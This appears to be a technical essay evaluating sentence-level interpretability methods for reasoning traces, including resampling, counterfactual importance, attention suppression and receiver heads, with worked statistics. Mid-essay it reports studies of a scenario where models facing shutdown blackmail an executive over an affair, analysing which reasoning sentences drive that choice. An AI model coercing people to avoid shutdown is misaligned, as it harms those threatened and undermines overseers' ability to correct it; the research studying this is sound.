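Eric Bigelow and colleagues had already resampled single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They tried alternative tokens at each position of a text, sampled several completions from each, and tracked how the distribution of outcomes changed along the text. They were looking for "forking tokens", whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. Bogdan and colleagues resample whole sentences, so an average trace needs about 144 cuts instead of more than 4,000.

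### Resampling importance and counterfactual importance

The method compares two sets of 100 rollouts for each sentence. One set starts just before the sentence, so the model writes a replacement, and the other starts just after it, so the original stays. Each additional sentence needs only 100 new rollouts, because the rollouts that start just after sentence 12 also start just before sentence 13. But neighbouring scores then share noise, because an unusual batch affects the scores of the sentences on both sides of the cut.

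Call the original sentence S and its replacement T. Resampling importance is

D_KL[ p(answer after T) ‖ p(answer after S) ].

Many replacements make the same point as the original in other words, so their rollouts are of little use for finding out what happens without the step. Counterfactual importance leaves them out:

D_KL[ p(answer after T, given that T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer after S) ].

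Bogdan and colleagues compare meanings with an embedding model, a small network that turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. The team chose 0.8 because it is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of the replacements count as different.

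Suppose that 80% of rollouts reach the correct answer when the model keeps a certain step, and that 100 resamples give these results:

| Replacements | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different meaning | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| Similar meaning | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 47 (47%) |

Treating all wrong answers as a single outcome, the resampling importance is

0.47 · ln(0.47/0.80) + 0.53 · ln(0.53/0.20) ≈ 0.27 nats,

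and the counterfactual importance is

0.25 · ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ 0.70 nats.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure, the change in the probability of reaching a given answer. In this example, the change is 80% - 47% = 33 percentage points without a filter and 80% - 25% = 55 points with one. They prove that the unfiltered change equals the filtered change times the probability that the model writes a different step, here 0.6 · 55 = 33. Their proof counts any change of wording as a different step, but the result also holds for a similarity filter if similar replacements lead to the correct answer as often as the original step does, as they do here.

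As the example shows, adding rollouts that behave like the original lowers a step's resampling importance because, apart from sampling noise, it can only bring the two distributions closer together. Bogdan and colleagues suggest the opposite, that resampling importance may overestimate steps whose replacements are mostly similar to the original.

### Overdetermined steps

The filter matters most for overdetermined steps, which the model would write again in much the same form. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampling a computation or problem setup step yields a replacement with a different meaning less often than resampling a planning or uncertainty management step. Without the filter, a calculation could score close to zero just because the model would almost always write it again.

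Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace is much less constrained. The team lists five of its replacements, two of which led to the correct answer. One of those two proposes converting the number to decimal, which repeats the original idea, so a good filter should exclude it. One of the three that led to a wrong answer starts by writing the first 6 as 0110. This is surprising because the four-bits-per-digit shortcut doesn't account for that leading zero.

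A step can get a low score even if the model needs it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. Working out one part of the expression may be necessary for the answer, but if the model would do this in every rollout, writing the step doesn't change the probability of success. Resampling measures how much difference the step made compared with what the model might have written instead.

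This also explains why a sentence that states the answer can score close to zero. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. After writing that the answer was therefore no, the model answered no 99% of the time. But the sentence had very little effect, because the earlier reasoning had already led the model to that decision.

### Effects on later sentences

The rollouts also contain new versions of the later reasoning, so researchers can use them to measure how a step affects later sentences. Sentence-to-sentence importance is the probability that a given later sentence appears when the step stays, minus the probability that it appears when a replacement with a different meaning takes the step's place. A rollout will rarely repeat the later sentence word for word, so the procedure looks for a sentence with a similar meaning:

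1. Collect the rollouts that keep the earlier sentence and those that replace it.
2. In each rollout, find the sentence whose embedding is most similar to that of the later sentence.
3. Count a match if the similarity is at least 0.8.
4. Subtract the share of rollouts with a match in the replaced set from the share in the kept set.

The formula in *Thought Anchors* uses only replacements with a different meaning, but the paper's pseudocode uses all of them. If the software follows the pseudocode, it will tend to underestimate the effects of overdetermined steps.

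Bogdan and colleagues applied the measure to an incorrect trace for a problem that asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers 1 to 488. The correct answer is 90, but the model gets 89 because it counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. Sentence 12 is a plan to count those fours, and it raises the probability of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. An increase of this size would occur, for example, if 71 of 100 rollouts that keep sentence 12 contained a match for sentence 16, compared with 32 of 100 that replace it.

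The score can also be negative. In sentence 39, the model adds up the fours to get 187. This sentence lowers the probability of sentence 83, where the model decides to recheck the fours in the hundreds place, by 0.22. Writing down a total may make the model less likely to recheck the count, but this is only one pair of sentences.

Small scores are less reliable. If a later sentence appears in about half of the rollouts, the difference in its frequency between two sets of 100 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.07. A score of 0.39 is well above that, but the paper calls a group of influences sizeable even though one of them is only 0.06, which could easily be chance.

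### Why the effect is total

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect on the answer and on later sentences, because the model rewrites everything after the cut. In the page-number trace, sentence 63 states that the difference is 89, sentence 64 remarks that the difference seems large, and sentence 65 proposes going through each step again. Sentence 63 raises the probability of sentence 64 by 0.24 and that of sentence 65 by 0.17, while sentence 64 raises the probability of sentence 65 by 0.32. Part of sentence 63's effect on sentence 65 therefore probably runs through sentence 64, but the score doesn't separate this part from the rest. For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues consider resampling imprecise for mapping logical connections.

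### Forced answers and handwritten replacements

To calculate forced-answer importance, Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace after each sentence, add the beginning of a final answer, and sample 100 answers. A sentence's score is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers sampled just before and just after it.

By this measure, computation sentences have the largest effects. By counterfactual importance, planning and uncertainty management score higher than computation and recalling facts, in both the Qwen and Llama models. These invented figures show how the two measures can come apart:

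| Last sentence before the cut | Correct if forced to answer | Correct if allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The one before the plan | 5% | 45% |
| The plan | 5% | 90% |
| The calculation | 85% | 92% |

The calculation accounts for all of the improvement when the model has to answer at once. When the model can continue, the plan accounts for most of it, because a model that has the plan will nearly always do the calculation. Forced answers are still useful for finding when the text contains enough to answer the question.

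Researchers can also write a replacement or an extra sentence themselves, but the model might never have written that sentence, and so may ignore or correct it. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Many models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. The team inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other traces generally had little effect on how often the model blackmailed the executive. Sentences that the model itself produced through resampling had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail.

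The advantage of resampled sentences is less clear in mathematics, where the model continued its previous line of reasoning after 32% of resampled insertions but only 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections may depend less on context. The argument for resampling in mathematics is therefore more that it measures what the model would otherwise have done than that it produces larger effects.

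### Noise, thresholds and cost

Counterfactual importance is least reliable for the steps that need the filter most, those whose replacements mostly keep the original meaning. Bogdan and colleagues warn of high variance when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning. Suppose that only 6 of the 100 replacements in the worked example differ, and that each still has a 25% chance of leading to the correct answer. There is an 18% chance that none of the six reaches it, which gives a score of 1.61 nats, and a 13% chance that exactly three do, which gives 0.22. The same step could therefore rank near the top or much lower.

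A KL divergence score is infinite if some answer appears after the replacements but never after the original, because the formula then divides by zero. This can easily happen with an important step, since all 100 rollouts that keep it may be correct. The software has to use a small probability instead of zero, and the score depends on which one it uses. If half of the rollouts with replacements are correct, the score is 1.6 nats when the software assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.01, and 2.8 nats when it assigns 0.001.

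Du and colleagues also object that KL divergence has no sign, and that shifts between irrelevant answers can inflate it. Their own measure avoids both problems, but not the sampling noise. They calculate that if the starting probability is near 50%, comparing two sets of 50 rollouts reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 rollouts per position. By the same formula, Bogdan and colleagues' 100 rollouts would reliably detect a change of about 20 points.

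Du and colleagues combine rollouts from neighbouring positions to detect smaller changes. They assume that the probability of reaching the trace's answer stays level for a stretch and then jumps, so 25 positions in a level stretch together provide 1,250 rollouts. This assumption sometimes fails, and in simulations where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, the method attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time.

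With this method, only 1.8% of steps in the main set of traces from Qwen3-1.7B changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 points. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the method leaves out changes that it can't attribute to a single step. Even so, most steps seem to have small effects, and resampling can't reliably rank them without many more rollouts.

The similarity threshold is another source of uncertainty. Because it is a median, about half of all replacements count as different even if a model nearly always repeats its original ideas. Macar and colleagues also use the median, but with a different embedding model, so the two studies may classify the same replacement differently. An embedding model could easily give "the total is 187" and "the total is 188" a similarity above 0.8, even when one corrects the other. The filter would then discard the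 correction, and the matching procedure would treat the correct total as a repeat of the wrong one. Du and colleagues did not test a filtered version of their measure because it is hard to judge when two steps differ.

Finally, resampling takes a lot of computation. If a typical rollout is half as long as a full trace, scoring every sentence of an average trace with 100 rollouts per sentence requires generating about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues call this the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to offline analysis than real-time monitoring. They suggest concentrating the rollouts on the most promising positions.

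In the interview experiment, Macar and colleagues resampled only once from each sentence, but used 500 traces for each version of a résumé. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. The averages show which kinds of sentence tend to change the decision, but one resample per sentence is too few to reliably rank the steps of a single trace.

### When the content comes back

Even if a replacement has a different meaning, the model may return to the original idea a few sentences later. Bogdan and colleagues found that the replacement for a computation sentence is usually another computation, so the model may do the calculations in a different order. The score then underestimates the idea's importance, because many of the rollouts that are supposed to lack the idea still contain it.

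Traces can also contain the same information more than once. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four types of intervention that changed or removed one step and left the rest of the trace in place. All four had very similar results, which the paper attributes to models recovering the answer from the other steps.

Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns, which they call resilience. They resample from the chosen sentence and find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original. If the similarity is above the median, they cut the trace at that sentence and resample from there. They repeat this until the idea no longer appears or they reach a set limit. For example, if an idea from sentence 10 returns in sentence 14, then in sentence 22 after another cut, and then not at all, its resilience is 2.

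They also define a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same formula as counterfactual importance, but includes only rollouts in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears anywhere after the cut. If an idea keeps returning, resampling repeatedly helps produce such rollouts.

In the worked example, 60 replacements had a different meaning, and 15 of them led to the correct answer. Suppose the original idea returned later in 15 of the 60 rollouts, and 12 of those were correct. Then only 3 of the other 45 were correct, about 7%. Using just those 45 raises the score from 0.70 to 1.27 nats. A step whose idea never returned would keep its original score, so the two steps could switch order.

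Macar and colleagues applied both scores to the blackmail scenario, using 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Counterfactual importance was fairly uniform across sentence types. On the stricter score, sentences that plan what to do stood out, while statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. These statements also had the lowest resilience, typically disappearing after one to four rounds of resampling.

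The high score for planning may overstate how much planning matters, because the stricter score selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the cut. A model that is about to blackmail someone will usually write a plan first. Keeping only the rollouts without such a plan therefore removes most of those that end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to choose it. The low score for self-preservation is harder to explain this way. Models resorted to blackmail about as often in rollouts that never mentioned survival, which is fairly good evidence that statements about survival were not causing the decision.

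## How closely the rankings match

Bogdan and colleagues analysed the trace about the base-16 number 66666 with resampling, attention suppression and receiver heads, so it allows a direct comparison. These are the main sentences that stood out:

| Sentence | What the model does in it | Method in which it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Suggests checking the answer of 20 bits | Suppression (affects 43 and 66) |
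| 13 | Proposes converting the number to decimal | Resampling (highest counterfactual importance) |
| 20 | Starts computing the terms of the sum | Receiver heads |
| 32 | Completes the sum, 419,430 | Suppression (affects 46 and 59) |
| 34 | Recalls a formula for the number of bits | Receiver heads |
| 42 | Recalls that the first answer was 20 | Receiver heads |
| 43 | States that the new answer is 19 | Suppression (affects 65) |
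| 46 | Proposes checking the calculations | Receiver heads |
| 59 | Accepts the result of the check | Receiver heads |
| 64 | Returns to the argument for 20 | Receiver heads |

No sentence stands out in two methods, although the six for receiver heads are only examples, and others may also score high.

Sentences 12 and 13 show the difference most clearly. In the rollouts, expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13. Sentence 12 already suggests converting the number, but the model may well then convert it to binary one digit at a time, which easily leads back to 20 bits. With suppression, sentence 12 has the far-reaching effects, including one on sentence 66, where the model finally attributes the discrepancy to leading zeros. Sentence 12 also mentions a leading zero, so part of that link may come from the shared wording.

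According to Bogdan and colleagues, receiver heads pick out sentences that start computations or state key conclusions, and suppression identifies many of the same sentences. Sentences 46 and 59, for example, both get high attention and appear in a suppression link. But in those links, they are the sentences that change when the model can't attend to sentence 32. In a ranking of steps by influence, these links would count toward sentence 32, which isn't one of the six examples.

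The methods agree more on which parts of the trace matter than on which exact sentences do. Sentence 12 is next to 13, sentence 43 is next to 42, and sentence 32 is two away from 34. These near misses are still useful, because someone debugging the trace would probably read the neighbouring sentences anyway. But they can also happen by chance. The model's answer settles after the first 74 sentences, and three sentences chosen at random from those 74 would all be within two sentences of another method's choices about 9% of the time.

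### What a correlation of 0.2 means

To compare whole rankings, researchers mostly use the Spearman correlation. They rank the sentences by each score and take the difference d between each sentence's two ranks. For n sentences without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 - 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² - 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated.

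A debugger mostly cares about the top of the ranking, and there the correlation can be misleading. Here are ten steps, ordered by an attention score, with two invented causal rankings:

| Rank by attention | Causal rank, case A | Causal rank, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |

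In both cases the squared rank differences add up to 132, so the correlation is 1 - 6 · 132/990 = 0.20. In case A, two of the three steps with the most attention are also among the three with the largest effects, while in case B none are. Pairs of rankings with the same correlation can therefore differ in their top-k overlap, which is the number of steps that two rankings share among their first k.

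The formula gives every part of the ranking equal weight. A sentence that moves from 1st to 4th place adds as much to the sum as one that moves from 101st to 104th, even though the second move doesn't matter and may be pure noise.

If agreement is similar throughout the ranking, a correlation gives a rough idea of how much overlap to expect. The next table assumes a trace of 144 sentences whose two scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the usual textbook model of correlated quantities. The last column shows how many sentences someone would have to read, in descending order of attention score, to have an even chance of reaching the one with the largest effect.

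| Spearman correlation | Chance that both scores order two random sentences the same way | Average overlap of the top fives | Sentences to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2 | 72 |
| 0.22 | 57% | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.35 | 62% | 0.7 | 25 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 1.9 | 5 |

Real scores may agree either more or less closely at the top than this model implies. For example, when Hartman and colleagues compared two models' attention scores on mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.70 and the top-five lists shared two or three sentences. But at a correlation near 0.2, a short list of high-attention sentences would be reliable only if agreement at the top were unusually strong.

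### The published correlations

Bogdan and colleagues calculated each correlation separately within each of their 20 traces and then averaged the results. These are the figures in the June 2025 version of *Thought Anchors*, before the team revised the paper:

| Comparison | What it ranks | Mean correlation | 95% interval | Positive traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | Sentences | .22 | .17 to .30 | 18 of 20 |
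| Receiver heads and suppression | Sentences | .19 | .10 to .28 | – |
| Suppression and resampling | Sentence pairs | .20 | .12 to .27 | 19 of 20 |
| The same, fewer than five sentences apart | Sentence pairs | .34 | .27 to .40 | – |

The scores clearly agree more than unrelated rankings would. If each trace were equally likely to show a positive or a negative correlation, the chance of 18 or more of the 20 being positive would be about 1 in 5,000. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the two traces from each problem aren't fully independent, but chance still seems a poor explanation. The agreement's usefulness depends on the size of the correlations, which Bogdan and colleagues describe more positively than the figures seem to justify. They call the correlations between suppression and resampling "substantial", given that the two methods measure partly different things and that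 the resampling scores are noisy. For the receiver-head comparison, they concede that the correlation is nominally weak to moderate but stress that it is consistent.

The first comparison's correlation of .22 describes how well a sentence's receiver-head score matches its effect on which distant sentences appear later, not its effect on the final answer. To measure that effect, Bogdan and colleagues took the sentence-to-sentence importance of each sentence for every later one, ignored the sign, and averaged the results, leaving out the nearest four sentences. They report no correlation between receiver-head scores and counterfactual importance, the measure by which sentence 13 stands out.

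A sentence's effect on the later text could differ a lot from its effect on the answer. A sentence such as "let me check that again" can lead to twenty sentences of checking that confirm the answer, so it changes much of the later text but has almost no effect on the answer. In the trace about page numbers, sentence 83 proposes rechecking the fours in the hundreds place. It raises the probability of sentence 86, which continues the check, by 0.43. That figure alone doesn't show whether sentence 83 changed the answer.

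Leaving out the nearest four sentences may well have lowered the correlation, because attention to the sentence just before is often strong and a step usually has a clear effect on the step that follows it. The exclusion makes the comparison more informative about distant influence, but it misses steps whose main effect is on the next sentence or two.

Ignoring the sign also gives sentences with no effect a score above zero. The positive and negative errors in their scores would tend to cancel in a plain average, but they can't cancel once the signs are removed. For later sentences that appear in about half of the rollouts, two sets of 100 rollouts differ by about 0.06 on average by chance alone. The rank of a sentence with no effect therefore depends partly on how noisy its comparisons are.

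The comparison between suppression and resampling tests whether the same pairs of sentences, such as 12 and 43, have high values in both matrices. Averaging over a column to score a sentence removes some of the noise in individual pairs, so rankings of steps made from the two matrices could correlate above .20. They could also correlate below .20 if the two methods spread a step's influence differently over the later text. The paper reports no correlation for these rankings.

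Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the correlation rises to .34 for nearby sentences because resampling scores reflect direct effects more closely there. Distance could also produce some of the rise. Both methods probably tend to give adjacent sentences higher values than sentences four apart, which would create a positive correlation even if their scores were otherwise unrelated. Comparing only pairs the same distance apart would show how much of the .34 remains.

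Receiver-head scores match suppression no better than they match resampling. This is a little surprising, because suppression removes attention, so a score based on attention might be expected to predict its effects best. The intervals around .19 and .22 overlap too much to rank the two, but there is no sign that the scores match suppression more closely.

### Position in the trace

Two scores can correlate because both depend on something else. If each correlated at .47 with a sentence's position, and they had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at about .47 · .47 = .22.

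Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position influences its receiver-head score. They report that they found no sign in exploratory analyses that this invalidated their findings, and their only correction was to leave out close neighbours. Position may also influence the resampling average, because the average for a sentence near the end covers only the few sentences after it, all fairly close, while the average for an early sentence includes many that are far away. If nearby sentences get both more attention and larger effects, late sentences will tend to score higher on both measures.

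Position could also make the agreement look weaker than it is, if it raises one score and lowers the other. Correlating the scores after removing the part of each that position predicts would test this. Until someone reports that result, it is unclear how much of the .22 reflects the sentences' content.

### How much noise hides

Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them. The standard correction for this uses each score's reliability, the correlation one would expect between two independent measurements of the same thing. On average,

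observed correlation = true correlation · √(reliability of score 1 · reliability of score 2).

Suppose the resampling score had a reliability of 0.5 and the attention score 0.8. The square root of 0.5 · 0.8 is 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.22 would imply a true correlation of 0.22 / 0.63, or about 0.35. Under the normal model above, the higher correlation would reduce the number of sentences to read from 40 to 25. This reduction applies only to finding the sentences with the largest true effects, and the attention score would agree no better with a ranking from 100 rollouts.

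These reliabilities are only illustrative, and 0.8 is probably too low for the attention scores. The true correlation would be about .32 if their reliability were 0.96, the earlier estimate for an average over 16 receiver heads.

The reliability of the resampling score matters more, and *Thought Anchors* doesn't estimate it. Researchers could do so with the existing rollouts by splitting each batch of 100 in half, scoring every sentence once with each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. The Spearman-Brown formula would then give the reliability of the full batch.

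Even without that estimate, noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Noise could shrink a true correlation of .70 to .22 only if the resampling score had a reliability of about 0.1. Repeating the measurement would then give an almost unrelated ranking, which seems unlikely for an average over many later sentences. A true correlation of .30 to .40 is more plausible. Noise could have weakened the match between suppression and resampling more, because that comparison uses individual pairs.

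The correction accounts only for random error. If position causes part of the observed correlation, dividing by 0.63 enlarges that part too.

### Agreement by type of sentence

Average scores for each type of sentence match better than the individual rankings do. In the Qwen model, Bogdan and colleagues found this pattern:

| Type of sentence | Attention from receiver heads | Counterfactual importance |
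|---|---|---|
| Planning | High | High |
| Uncertainty management | High | High |
| Self-checking | High | Low |
| Recalling facts | Lower | Lower |
| Computation | Very low | Lower |

Planning and uncertainty management score high on both measures, including in the Llama model. The differences in attention are less visible in that model, but planning, uncertainty management and self-checking each still receive significantly more attention than computation and fact recall.

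Self-checking sentences, which verify earlier steps, are the exception. They mostly come in the second half of a trace, when the model often already has its final answer. Later sentences attend to them through the receiver heads, but replacing them seldom changes the answer. Sentence 46 of the base-16 trace, "Wait, let me check my calculations again", is typical. The model has already calculated 19 by then, and the check confirms its arithmetic.

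The disagreement over self-checking partly depends on how GPT-4o labelled the sentences. It labelled sentence 46 as self-checking, but it labelled a very similar proposal in the page-number trace, to recheck the hundreds place, as uncertainty management. It labelled sentence 66, where the model works out that leading zeros don't count, as planning. If many checks were labelled as uncertainty management, self-checking and uncertainty management probably differ more in counterfactual importance than the averages suggest.

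The choice of causal test matters even more. Computation sentences receive the least attention of the types in the table and have fairly low counterfactual importance, so the two measures agree about them. But they rank highest on forced-answer importance, so that test disagrees with attention about them.

Agreement between types is also weak evidence of agreement within them. An average trace has about 22 planning sentences and 20 that manage uncertainty. Someone who knows that these types tend to matter can find them by reading the text, without computing attention scores. The scores would add something if they showed which of those 42 sentences to look at, but the published averages don't test this. Much of the .22 could come from differences between types, with attention predicting almost nothing among sentences of the same type.

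The base-16 trace hints at how loose the connection is. The six example sentences with high attention have five different labels: planning, recalling facts, uncertainty management, self-checking and summarising results. Only sentence 20 is labelled planning, although planning is one of the types with the highest average attention.

### The legal replication

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz wrote *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, the legal replication, in early 2026 as a five-day project for the ARENA training programme. They used a language model to generate 92 criminal cases and had a model judge each case ten times. Most of their analysis concerns the 18 cases in which guilty and innocent verdicts each came up at least three times. Selecting these cases is like choosing mathematics problems that the model solves only some of the time.

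They used different models for different methods:

| Method | Model | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 18 cases, 100 rollouts |
| Resampling, with further tests of the model's internals | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 cases, 10 rollouts |
| Deleting sentences, receiver heads | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Case 21 shown in detail |

JeaniceK and colleagues averaged the attention to each sentence over the whole trace and compared it with the sentence's causal importance, measured by how much the verdict changed when they resampled the sentence. The correlation was .23, apparently for the small Qwen model, since that is the model whose attention they show.

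This number and the .22 from *Thought Anchors* measure different things, although they are close. JeaniceK and colleagues used ordinary attention, without selecting receiver heads, and measured effects on the verdict instead of on later sentences. They also used the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so a few extreme values can change it a lot. If anything, their comparison is closer to what someone debugging wants to know, because it concerns the verdict.

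It is also much less precise. With 10 rollouts per sentence and a verdict about equally likely to go either way, the difference between two sets of rollouts has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The trace the team discusses in most detail has about 26 sentences, so five traces of that length would contain about 130. Even if those sentences were independent, the 95% interval around .23 would run from about .06 to .39. JeaniceK and colleagues say the weak correlation could reflect either a real separation between attention and importance or too little data.

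They also found that most of the pivotal sentences, the ones whose resampling changed the verdict a lot, received below-average attention. This is weaker evidence against attention scores than it sounds, because most sentences will be below average if a few take much of the attention. JeaniceK and colleagues report that recent sentences did take much of it, regardless of their importance. A fairer test would be whether pivotal sentences fall below the average more often than other sentences do.

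The team then looked at attention from the sentence that gives the verdict, a measure similar to the answer-based scores described earlier. They found no clear tendency for that sentence to attend to pivotal sentences. In case 21, sentence 18 was both pivotal and among the five that received the most attention, but the team describes the matching examples as cherry-picked.

Pivotal sentences in the legal traces mostly recalled facts, and planning and uncertainty management were less prominent than in mathematics. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that judging a case requires bringing together many facts, while mathematics depends more on planning. This is plausible, but fact recall is also common in the traces, so many pivotal sentences would be of that type even if the average fact mattered no more than the average plan. Either way, a rule of thumb such as "look at the planning sentences"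 may not work in other subjects.

The legal study found receiver heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly in layers 19 to 31, with patterns similar to those in mathematics. It did not correlate the attention from these heads with the resampling results, which came from other models, so it is unclear whether receiver heads would have matched those results better than average attention.

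### Convergence or little overlap

*Thought Anchors* describes a surprising degree of shared structure across the three methods. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues, a team that includes the original researchers, go further and state that "Black-box and white-box methods converge on same sentences". Black-box methods, such as resampling, need only the text a model writes, while white-box methods use its internal activity. JeaniceK and colleagues, by contrast, report very little overlap between the sentences that score highest on different measures.

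Both descriptions could reflect the same underlying level of agreement. If two rankings correlate at .22, the normal model predicts that their top fives share an average of about 0.5 sentences in a trace of 144 sentences. In a trace of 26, they would share about 1.5 on average, compared with about 1 by chance. That difference is too small to see by looking at a few traces. JeaniceK and colleagues judged the overlap by eye, so their observation is about as consistent with a weak correlation as with none.

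The claim that resampling and receiver heads converge is reasonable for two sentence types, planning and uncertainty management, and in the limited sense that the correlations are above zero. It is too strong for individual sentences. If the two methods converged on the same sentences, the correlation should be much higher than .22, unless nearly all the agreement were among the very highest-ranked sentences. The top-k overlap would have tested that possibility, but *Thought Anchors* reports only correlations, averages by type and the base-16 example.

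The mismatch that JeaniceK and colleagues saw in legal reasoning does not show that the methods disagree there, because it could come from the models, the subject, the small number of rollouts or the methods. They say that their mix of models prevented them from checking the original correlation between resampling and suppression.

### Other comparisons

Bogdan and colleagues tested the receiver heads themselves by disabling them in the Qwen model and having it solve 32 problems, 16 times each. With 512 receiver heads disabled, over a quarter of all the heads in the model, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling the same number of other heads in each layer lowered it to 37.3%. With 256 heads disabled, the figures were much closer, at 48.8% and 52.7%, and disabling 128 made no significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. But a head can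 be useful to the model even if the sentences it attends to don't determine the answer.

A small follow-up, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, comes closer to linking the two measures by disabling the receiver heads and measuring counterfactual importance again, using one problem and 12 rollouts. If planning sentences had their effect mainly through receiver heads, disabling those heads should make planning less important. Instead, the counterfactual importance of planning doubled, and that of computation fell. Disabling random heads also made planning more important but reduced the importance of every other sentence type to about zero. With only 12 rollouts, these changes could easily be noise, and other heads might compensate for the missing receiver heads. The result doesn't support the idea that planning sentences work mainly through receiver heads, but it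 is only weak evidence against it.

*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) examines whether pivotal sentences are distinctive to reasoning models by comparing one such model with Gemma-3-4B-IT, an ordinary instruction-following model. The answer wouldn't show whether attention scores identify those sentences.

The most useful comparison would be between attention scores and effects on the final answer, using a single model and 100 rollouts per sentence. An interactive page called *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors* already shows the necessary scores side by side. It displays resampling scores, including counterfactual importance, from the rollouts that the *Thought Anchors* team published, alongside an attention score calculated by following paths back from the answer. If the answer puts a weight of 0.5 on one token, and that token puts 0.4 on an earlier one, the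 path contributes 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2 to the earlier token's score. The score is the sum of the contributions from all paths with a chosen number of links.

Such a score could give sentence 13 of the base-16 trace some credit for influencing the answer through the sentences in between, which direct attention from the answer would not capture. Readers can compare the highlighted passages on the page, but it gives no correlation or top-k overlap. Both would be simple to calculate from the displayed scores, after averaging the attention over the same pieces of text that the resampling scores use.

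## Why attention weight and causal effect differ

The attention a sentence gets can differ from its causal effect for several reasons. Some involve what an attention head does with its weights, and others involve how researchers reduce billions of weights to one number per sentence. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to the low correlations in reasoning traces, but they should produce different errors, so researchers could test them separately.

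### A large weight can move little information

An attention head takes a vector, which is a list of numbers, from each token and adds these vectors up in proportion to its weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as

y = α₁ · f(x₁) + α₂ · f(x₂) + … + αₙ · f(xₙ).

Here αⱼ is the weight on token j, xⱼ is the list of numbers stored at that token, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector that the head computes from it. The head calculates the weight and the value vector separately, so a token can have a large weight and a short vector. The size of its contribution is the weight times the vector's length:

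| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

Token A ranks first by attention score but contributes the least. Token B contributes more than three times as much with a sixth of the attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how attention weight relates to the length of the vector it multiplies in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. BERT puts a lot of attention on the marker that separates passages, but the rank correlation between weight and vector length there is -.69, so the two largely cancel out. The correlation is -.25 for commas and full stops and -.06 for all other tokens. Vector lengths also vary fairly little, typically within 22% of the average, so the weight is a decent guide to the size of the contribution for ordinary words in BERT.

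The receiver-head score uses only attention weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it multiplies would be an easy improvement, but the score still wouldn't measure causal effect, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, or later layers may not use the head's output.

### Attention sinks

Many of the tokens with large weights and short vectors are attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention from nearly all later tokens but contribute little. Sinks probably exist because a head's weights must add up to 1, even when no token has information useful to that head. Weight placed on a token with a short value vector has little effect on the head's output. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks appear in a wide range of models, including ones that process images.

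The usual sink is the first token of the input. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how attention falls with distance. In a small Llama model, average attention to the token 95 places back was about an eighth of that to the token 5 places back. At 100 places back, it jumped to 3.7 times the 5-place level because the sampling scheme made that token the first in the input. Dangal and Shakya had to exclude this distance from their analysis.

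Sinks inside the trace are a bigger problem than a sink at the start of the input, which comes before the trace and so can't raise any step's score. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks inside traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, apparently the main model in *Thought Anchors*. In one trace, tokens at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Such tokens typically carry little meaning and can appear anywhere in the text.

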